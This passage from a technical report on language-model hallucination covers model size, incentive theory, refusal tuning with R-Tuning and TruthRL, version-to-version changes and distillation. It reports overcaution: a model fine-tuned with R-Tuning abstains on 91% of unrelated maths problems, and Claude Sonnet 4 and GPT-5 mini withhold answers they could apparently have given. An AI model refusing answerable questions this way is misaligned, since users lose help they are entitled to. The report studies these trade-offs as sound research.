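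These two groups differ in more than size. Only Google and OpenAI had models in both, and training methods differ between vendors and between releases. Vendors also don't publish parameter counts for the large proprietary models. The checker's decisions matched those of human judges only 79% of the time for recognition and 88% for details.

Two of the small models have very different hallucination rates despite their similar size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each recognised the subject in 38.8% of questions. In the other 61.2%, Llama sometimes abstained and Gemma hardly ever did. Llama described the wrong thing in 30.0% of all questions and Gemma in 58.7%. As a share of only the questions where the model didn't recognise the subject, the equivalent of a hallucination rate, these figures are 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

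Larger models can differ in the same way. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and abstained on 0.6% of the questions. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer than half as many parameters and abstained on 38%. When they answered, Kimi K2 got the subject wrong 24% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 11% of the time.

### Does a larger model guess less?

Artificial Analysis plots accuracy and hallucination rate against total parameters for the open models it tests. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size but that larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer and generally more capable model more than twice its size.

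Li's results allow a closer comparison because they include several sizes from the same family. The hallucination rates below are for the fifth tier, where small models have very little knowledge. The rates are approximate because they are calculated from Li's rounded figures.

| | Parameters | Accuracy, all tiers | Hallucination rate, fifth tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 24% | 6% |
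| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 32% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 52% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 20% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 33% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 40% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 47% | 100% |

Accuracy rises with model size at a similar pace in the Llama and Gemma families, as the line predicts. The hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model guesses, hardly changes with size in either family, even between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The two families' rates are more than 90 points apart at every size.

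These two families are unusually consistent. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the same calculation gives 82% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 397-billion one, so the larger model guesses somewhat less. In Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model had a rate of about 45%, against 13% for the 70-billion one. But in the next release, Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model had a rate of 3%, so the rate fell more between releases at the same size than it did with 62 billion extra parameters. Rates also differ between vendors at the same size. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, is somewhat more accurate overall than Llama 3.1 8B, but its rate was 97%.

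A larger model could still have an advantage when a question has no answer, because its training covered more of what does exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about made-up concepts, gives only partial support for this. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 generally abstained more, up to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated much more, and so did the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In some cases these largest models did worse than the smallest in their family.

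### Comparing the two effects

The identity makes it possible to put size and guessing on the same scale. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%. Its error share is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. According to Li's line, a model a tenth of the size would get 44.1% right. The possible changes are then:

- Tenfold smaller, same hallucination rate: 0.559 × 0.50 = 28%, an increase of 8 points
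- Same size, hallucination rate of 90%: 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%, an increase of 16 points
- Both changes: 0.559 × 0.90 = 50%, an increase of 30 points

For size alone to add those 16 points, accuracy would have to fall by 32 points, which on Li's line means a model about a hundred times smaller. By contrast, vendors have changed their models' hallucination rates by 40 points or more within a year. The combined increase is larger than 8 plus 16 because a smaller model has more questions to guess at, so a habit of guessing produces more wrong answers. If the hallucination rate were 10%, shrinking the model tenfold would add 1.6 points.

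These numbers depend on the questions. The 15.9 points are an average over Li's seven tiers, and size matters most for moderately obscure facts, which large models have learned and small ones haven't. A tenfold increase in size adds 30 points on the fourth tier, compared with about 7 on the easiest, which nearly every model can answer, and 2 on the hardest, which almost none can. In a test of only fourth-tier questions, a tenfold smaller model would have an error share about 15 points higher, nearly as much as the change in guessing adds.

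This calculation can't be done properly for GPT, Claude or Gemini because their vendors don't publish parameter counts. Li's estimates of those counts are derived from accuracy, so using them to explain differences in accuracy would be circular. Each model's accuracy can be measured directly, but it reflects all of the model's knowledge, whether that came from size or from better training data. In the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Haiku, knowledge from all sources mattered only about a third as much as guessing.

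## How does training a model to admit ignorance change its rate, and what does it cost?

Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B are about the same size, but on Li's fifth tier one had a hallucination rate of 3% and the other 97%. Gaps like this probably come from post-training, in which developers can teach a model to abstain. That training can cut the hallucination rate by tens of percentage points, but it also makes the model withhold some answers that would have been right. In some cases the model withholds almost no right answers, and in others it withholds about one for every wrong answer it avoids.

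### Why models guess by default

The best-known theory is in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI. Its first half concerns pretraining, and works by turning writing into a yes-or-no problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible falsehoods, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how many:

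share of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (number of valid responses / number of possible errors) − *δ*

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is close to zero. The term *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. If a model is calibrated, statements it gives a 70% chance, for example, are true about 70% of the time. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a systematically over- or underconfident model could predict its training text better by correcting that bias.

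For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, in which the share of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. A model trained to imitate text full of birthdays will also produce birthdays for people it has never read about. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

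Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of abstaining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Both versions assume error-free training text, so real models should do worse.

According to the second half of the theory, hallucinations persist after post-training because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

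*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so reinforcement learning based on their ratings can also reward a model for confidently inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance.

But every vendor faces roughly the same leaderboards and human tastes, so the theory is better at explaining why models guess than why some guess much more than others. The differences could come from how heavily each developer penalises wrong answers in training. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numerical scores. Two developers could follow that ranking and still end up with very different hallucination rates.

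### When a guess is worth making

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Under the net score, a wrong answer loses *k* points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any chance of being right justifies a guess. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions such guesses slightly raise the score. With *k* = 1, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

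An invented example shows how the penalty affects the hallucination rate. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, a 60% chance on each of 20 and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 40. Only the penalty changes between rows of the table, while the model's knowledge stays the same.

| Penalty *k* | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
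|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes 36 wrong answers and only 4 right ones, because the model first stops answering the questions where its guesses are least likely to be right. Raising it from 1 to 9 removes 8 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still put the model with no penalty first, because it gives the most right answers.

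The example assumes that the model can distinguish guesses that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it would have to abstain at random, which would remove the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how well four models adjust when the question states the scoring rule. They gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining from every question. A user who asks a model to be careful will get some extra caution, but less than the consequences of a wrong answer warrant.

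They also tried a simple remedy. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the questions stated no scoring rule, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

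### Two objections

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining and nothing else. This is their reply to the main objection to the theory, which is that better incentives can't remove hallucination because it is inevitable, as the title of the 2023 paper suggests. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, and the lower limit on hallucination wouldn't apply to it because it would fail to imitate ordinary text. Post-training can move a model in that direction because it no longer aims purely at predicting text. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

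The reply is logically sound, but the program it describes would not be useful enough to sell. The practical question is how many right answers a useful model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

Another objection is that models make mistakes about things they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one out. A typical case describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as possible answers. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models gave wrong answers between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very common association, like the one between Einstein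 and relativity, can override the detail that should decide the answer.

This suggests a limit to what abstention training can do. If a model has the facts but combines them wrongly, it may be quite confident in the result, and training it to abstain when it is unsure wouldn't help. This objection doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose framework also allows for errors that come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. It also has less force for SimpleQA or Li's questions, which mostly ask for a single fact.

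### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Refusal tuning is post-training that teaches a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. An early method, R-Tuning (2024), does this with supervised fine-tuning. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran a version of it as a comparison for their own method. (This is a different Wei from the one who led SimpleQA.) Their version has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with some randomness in its answers.
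2. If all 256 answers are wrong, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting mixture of real answers and "I don't know".

The second step is there because ordinary fine-tuning can make hallucination worse. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the correct answers to all the training questions, including those it could not answer, the model learned to respond even when it lacked the knowledge and stopped abstaining altogether.

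The table gives Wei and colleagues' closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets. They use "hallucination rate" for the error share, so the last column is converted from their figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
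| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

R-Tuning cut the hallucination rate from 78% to 42%, but the model lost more than a third of its right answers. The labels alone don't explain this loss, because a question kept its real answer in the training data if the model got it right even once in 256 attempts.

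More likely, the model learned to say "I don't know" much too broadly. Wei and colleagues also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training questions. The model solved 83% of them before R-Tuning. Afterward, it abstained on 91% and solved 2%.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. A grader marks each one, and a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training then makes answers more or less likely according to how they compare with the rest of the group:

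advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the average score is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from the pair. In a group with one abstention and one right answer, the average is 0.5, so training makes the abstention less likely.

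This scoring reproduces the threshold for *k* = 1. When a share *q* of the model's attempts at a question are right, those attempts average 2*q* − 1 points, which is less than the 0 for abstaining exactly when *q* is below 50%. R-Tuning's labels describe the model as it was before training, but these comparisons change as the model does. When Wei and colleagues added labels like R-Tuning's to their method, the results got slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels being out of date.

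TruthRL, shown in the last row of the table, lowered the hallucination rate further than R-Tuning did. The model got 31.0% of answers right, down from 32.1% before training. That small drop understates the effect of learning to abstain a little, because reinforcement learning also gave the model practice at answering. A fairer baseline is the same model trained with the same reinforcement learning but no credit for abstaining, which got 36.7% right. Compared with that baseline, learning to abstain reduced right answers by 5.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 42.8 points. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the same comparison gives reductions of 10.0 and 57.7 points.

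The caution didn't spread to mathematics, either. The model trained with TruthRL solved 85% of the GSM8K problems and abstained on only 3%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining on one of the four question sets. They gave the model retrieved documents, so these aren't closed-book results. If an abstention scores *a*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when 2*q* − 1 is greater than *a*, which gives the thresholds below.

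| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The pattern matches the invented example. The first step up reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1, while the second reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. A developer can change a model's hallucination rate substantially by changing one number in training, without changing the model's size or pretraining. If commercial vendors train in a similar way, this would explain how their models' rates can change so much in a few months.

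Abstaining well doesn't seem to require a large model. OpenAI argues that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence each time. The TruthRL experiments at least show that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can learn to abstain well.

### Successive versions of commercial models

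Researchers outside Google and Anthropic can't train Gemini or Claude with and without refusal tuning, so the closest they can get is to compare one version of a model with the next.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are the cleanest comparison. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026, accuracy went from 55.9% for 3 Pro to 55.3% for 3.1 Pro, while the hallucination rate fell from 90.9% to 49.9%. That is a drop of 41 points, or 38 using the 88% reported when Gemini 3 Pro came out. On the test's 6,000 questions, the newer model gave about 1,070 fewer wrong answers and only 39 fewer right ones.

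The change was even larger for Z.ai's GLM-5. Its hallucination rate was 34%, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7, and its accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from its caution. With reasoning mode off, its hallucination rate was 41%, compared with 52% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 22.4%. Its share of wrong answers fell by the same 5.9 points, so its net score didn't change.

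We can compare all these cases by the share of the answers a model stopped giving that were right. That share is the right answers lost, divided by the right answers lost plus the wrong answers avoided. With *k* = 1, abstaining was worth it if the share is below 50%.

| | Right answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Right share of withdrawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 17.8 | 4% |
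| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 2.4 | 39.0 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: TruthRL, against the same training without credit for abstaining | 5.7 | 42.8 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: R-Tuning, against no training | 12.2 | 19.6 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 50% |

The two Llama rows come from controlled experiments, but the commercial rows don't. The commercial percentages would be accurate only if the newer model knew exactly as much as the older one. If it had learned new facts, the right answers it gained would offset some of those it withheld, and the loss of right answers would look smaller than it was.

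Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to the same obscure questions. Models that share parameters often make identical mistakes, while unrelated models almost never do. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 gave the same wrong answer in about 1% of the cases where both were wrong, which suggests that Z.ai trained GLM-5 from scratch or nearly so. The 6% therefore probably reflects both greater caution and new knowledge.

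The timing fits the incentive theory. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues published a test that penalises wrong answers, and by March 2026 the test counted towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 came out between those dates with sharply lower hallucination rates. But two cases are weak evidence, and many other models on the March leaderboard still had rates above 80%.

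### Did the models know what they declined to answer?

The loss of accuracy looks much larger on Li's obscure facts, where it fell 21.5 points, from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li describes this as a hidden downside of "safety tuning".

The label "safety tuning" is misleading here because it usually means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and asking what year a museum opened isn't harmful. Admitting ignorance is a different behaviour, and TruthRL shows that developers can train it directly. Training Sonnet 4 to refuse dangerous requests may also have made it more hesitant to answer questions about museums, but Li's results don't show this.

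As Li acknowledges, the study also did not test whether Sonnet 4 could have correctly answered the questions it declined. Sonnet 4 may have had as much knowledge as its predecessor and answered fewer questions. It may also have had less knowledge, for example because Anthropic made it smaller or trained it on different text.

There is some indirect evidence that refusals can account for a good part of the loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower on Li's test with reasoning mode on than with it off, and Li attributes such drops largely to more refusals. Both scores come from the same model, so missing facts can't explain the difference. The drop is about half of the gap between the two Sonnets. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the test. On AA-Omniscience, reasoning mode lowered the same model's hallucination rate from 52% to 39% and its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

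Telling a model to answer anyway is the direct way to test whether it abstains on questions it could get right. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, the small OpenAI model that abstained on about half of SimpleQA and scored two points below the older o4-mini on accuracy. When they stated in the questions that wrong answers carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5 mini became the more accurate of the two. So it had been abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly, probably more than two points' worth, and o4-mini had led on accuracy because it guessed more often.

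A forced answer can still be right by luck, but this is rare when the answer is a name or a date. A more informative version of the test would repeat only the questions the model had declined, require an answer to each, and count how many were right. If 10% were right, abstaining would be the better choice under most penalties for wrong answers. If 70% were right, the training would have made the model abstain too often for most purposes.

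Li lists the recovery of such withheld facts as an open question, so the 50% for Sonnet 4 can be interpreted in two ways. If Sonnet 4 knew as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was bad at choosing which answers to withhold, because half of those it dropped would have been right. If it knew less, it couldn't have given some of the lost answers, and its abstentions were better chosen than they look. Even if it knew as much, a lawyer checking citations might prefer Sonnet 4. When a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer with a 50% chance of being right does more harm than good on average.

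## Does distillation make a student hallucinate more?

R-Tuning and TruthRL both teach a model to abstain by checking which questions that same model gets right. In distillation, the training answers come from a larger model, which can usually answer questions that the student can't. A student that imitates those answers may learn to answer even when it lacks the fact.

Experiments partly support the worry that output distillation makes a student hallucinate more. In the most direct test, training on a larger model's labels more than doubled a student's wrong answers, but it also added about as many right answers as wrong ones. The evidence on soft-label distillation is more favourable but less direct. Most of the experiments used small or old models, and none compared a released model's closed-book hallucination rate with and without distillation.

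### Learning facts the model didn't have

The worry is known as the knowledge-mismatch hypothesis. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, illustrate it with questions about Joe Biden. A model might have learned in pretraining that Biden led the United States, but not which state he represented in the Senate. Fine-tuning on the first fact teaches the model to retrieve what it knows, but fine-tuning on the second teaches it to answer such questions with the name of a state even when it doesn't know which one is correct. A mismatch can also occur when the model knows more than the person writing the training answers. If that person doesn't know who succeeded Biden and writes "I don't know", a model that knows the answer learns to withhold it.

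Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and questions built from Wikidata. To find out which facts the model had, they collected 170 answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all the answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

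They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

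accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

If half the training facts are known and half unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points and learning the unknown half takes away about 4.2.

After 50 passes through a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of questions about facts it had previously recalled every time, compared with 96% when training stopped early. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still answered 98% of these questions correctly.

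Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. Their training sets contained only answers, so the models presumably kept answering everything, with a hallucination rate near 100% throughout. Their result is therefore about recall, the other factor in the error share. It shows that learning unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones, but not whether it also makes the model less likely to abstain.

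In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the lost facts. They trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. A model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then levelled off for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals. At that point, it also started making overconfident wrong predictions about people it had never seen.

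A model fine-tuned on biographies of new people lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly helped. The parts of the network that direct attention to a person's name hardly changed, and a much simpler network without those parts showed the same forgetting. Learning new facts therefore seems to disrupt old ones in the layers that store facts.

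The two studies differ on how soon the harm appears. PaLM 2-S got worse mainly after many passes through the training data, while the small models got worse almost immediately. The small models were trained only on biographies, so their results may overstate how quickly a large general model would forget. If PaLM 2-S is the better guide, a developer who makes only a few passes through a teacher's text should see little of this effect.

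### Learning when to answer

A model can pick up a habit of guessing without memorising any new facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that when a model can't connect unfamiliar training questions to their individual answers, it lowers its training error by learning a "blind guess" based on the kind of response those questions usually get. It later gives the same guess in response to other unfamiliar questions.

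They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct letters for questions familiar to the model were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new but familiar questions, the trained model favoured the correct letter. As questions became less familiar, its predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C.

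They also fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using three versions of the training answers:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers, but no longer matched to the unfamiliar questions, its tendency to abstain didn't depend on familiarity.

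The third version matters for distillation because it shows that the abstentions in the training data have to be on questions unfamiliar to the student itself, no matter how many abstentions there are.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. When a right answer earned 2 points and both wrong answers and abstentions lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it abstained. The second scheme is equivalent to a penalty of *k* = 1.5, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

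If this account is correct, a teacher can change a student's behaviour without transferring much knowledge. When a question is unfamiliar, the student defaults to the kind of response the teacher gave to such questions in the training data. A knowledgeable teacher will have answered many of them confidently and correctly, so the student will sometimes answer confidently too, even though it lacks the teacher's knowledge.

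### A direct test with a larger model's labels

Wee and Baghdadi tested the hypothesis with two sizes of the original LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, and TriviaQA. They used 80% of the questions for training and kept the rest for testing. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the 7-billion-parameter model each training question, such as where the Breeders' Cup horse race took place in 1988.
2. If its reply contains a correct answer, such as Churchill Downs, use the correct answer as the training label. Otherwise, use "I don't know".
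3. Make a second set of labels in the same way, using the replies of the 13-billion-parameter model.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the 7B model on each set, then compare the two copies on the test questions.

The first copy learned to abstain on questions the 7B model had failed, and the second on questions the 13B model had failed. The table shows the results on 17,524 test questions after one to five passes (epochs) through the training data. The hallucination rates and the last column are calculated from Wee and Baghdadi's counts.

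| Epochs | Wrong, 7B labels | Wrong, 13B labels | Hallucination rate, 7B labels | Hallucination rate, 13B labels | Right share of extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 6.5% | 12.8% | 71% |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 6.9% | 14.5% | 15% |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 6.1% | 22.3% | 37% |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 3.9% | 11.3% | 55% |

The larger model's labels led to more wrong answers at every epoch, 125% more on average. Right answers also rose, by 11% on average. The difference in wrong answers was clear after one epoch, much sooner than the damage Gekhman and colleagues found. This fits the idea that a model learns when to answer well before it memorises unfamiliar facts.

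After the fifth epoch, the copy trained on the 7B model's own labels gave 6,614 right answers, 426 wrong ones and 10,484 abstentions. Its accuracy was therefore 37.7%, and its hallucination rate was 426 / (426 + 10,484) = 3.9%. The copy trained on the 13B model's labels gave 7,475 right answers, 1,134 wrong ones and 8,915 abstentions, for an accuracy of 42.7% and a hallucination rate of 11.3%. The identity gives these error shares:

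- 7B labels: 0.623 × 0.039 = 2.4%
- 13B labels: 0.573 × 0.113 = 6.5%

By the same calculation used for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, greater readiness to guess adds 4.4 points and higher accuracy subtracts 0.4, which gives the 4.0-point difference.

The student probably already had some of the answers behind the higher accuracy, but had learned to withhold them when trained on the other labels. It probably didn't learn new facts from the 13B model, because the test questions were different from the training questions and the labels could rarely have supplied the answers.

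This makes the result less bad than a 125% increase suggests. Over the five epochs combined, the copy trained on the 13B labels gave 7,872 more answers, of which 3,935 were right and 3,937 were wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*k* = 1), the two sets of labels are about equally good, but if it does nine times as much harm, the 13B labels are far worse.

### What the test leaves open

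The 13B model got more questions right, so its labels included fewer examples of "I don't know". Wee and Baghdadi say this is probably why their student abstained less. The extra wrong answers therefore have two possible explanations. The student may have learned to guess because it was trained on answers outside its own knowledge, or it may have had fewer examples of abstaining to learn from.

The two explanations are hard to separate because whenever the 13B model knew something the 7B model didn't, its labels replaced an "I don't know" with an answer the student couldn't have known. One way to separate them would be to start with the 7B model's own labels and delete "I don't know" questions until their proportion matched that in the 13B set. A student trained on this reduced set would have less practice at abstaining but would see no unfamiliar answers. If it gave as many wrong answers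 as the student trained on the 13B labels, the reduced practice could explain the errors without a mismatch.

Kang and colleagues' third training set helps only a little here, because it shows that the placement of abstentions matters when their number stays the same, while Wee and Baghdadi's labels changed both the placement and the number. Their account does predict that the student's hallucination rate should rise by about the share of its unfamiliar training questions that the teacher could answer. This could be checked, but Wee and Baghdadi don't report that share.

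Their procedure also differs from ordinary output distillation because they replaced the 13B model's wrong answers with "I don't know", so the student never trained on the teacher's false statements. In ordinary distillation, a teacher that guesses would pass on both its false statements and the example of guessing. The experiment probably understates the risk in this respect.

The results were also noisy. With the 13B labels, the number of wrong answers rose from 1,459 to 2,150 between the third and fourth epochs, then fell to 1,134. Wee and Baghdadi tested only one pair of models, both from early 2023, and the teacher was less than twice the student's size. Li's line relating size to accuracy would put such a pair only about 4 points apart. DeepSeek has distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 into models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, and the same line would put that pair about 42 points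 apart. If mismatch is the cause, its effect could be much larger in models that small.

### Matching probabilities instead of text

Soft-label distillation could avoid some of this overconfidence because it shows the student how sure the teacher is. The student's training error for each token is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

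error = Σ *P*(teacher) × ln [*P*(teacher) / *P*(student)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. In the earlier example of the obscure composer, the teacher gave Vienna a probability of 60%, Prague 30% and all other cities 10%. Suppose one student matches these probabilities exactly, while an overconfident one gives Vienna 95%, Prague 3% and the rest 2%. Treating the other cities as a single option, their training errors are:

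| | Matching student | Overconfident student |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's text, "Vienna" | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0 | 0.58 |

Training on the teacher's probabilities, or soft labels, penalises the overconfidence that training on the single sentence rewards. But soft labels convey the teacher's uncertainty, not the student's. If the teacher is 99% sure the answer is Vienna, training on its probabilities is almost the same as training on the text, and a student that has never come across the composer still learns to answer confidently without knowing the answer.

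In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared soft-label distillation with ordinary training. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available 12-billion-parameter model, on a million passages of web text from FineWeb. They then used the same passages to distil it into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and to train another copy of the small model directly. To test memorisation, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

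The distilled student reproduced 0.07% of the passages and the directly trained model 0.17%, about 2.4 times as many. Two other model families showed the same pattern. The student also predicted new text slightly better, so it hadn't simply learned less.

To explain this, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised but the student had not. The directly trained model gave the real text a high probability even though its predictions were otherwise quite uncertain. They call this "forced memorization". The student's predictions were also uncertain, but it gave the real text a lower probability. In their view, soft labels allow a small model's predictions to stay uncertain on text that it can't model well.

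Soft labels should reduce hallucination if the same thing happened with facts, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. They chose the 696 passages because the student had failed to reproduce them, so it was almost certain to give the real text a lower probability. The teacher had memorised these passages too, so it probably predicted them with near certainty, leaving little uncertainty to pass on. They did flatten the probabilities somewhat in training, and flattening them more reduced memorisation further. Reciting a web page word for word is also a different ability from answering a question, and they didn't count false answers.

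They also tried output distillation by having the teacher continue each passage from its first 50 tokens and training the student on the result. This student also memorised only 0.07% of the original passages, which is not very surprising because the student saw the original continuation only when the teacher happened to reproduce it.

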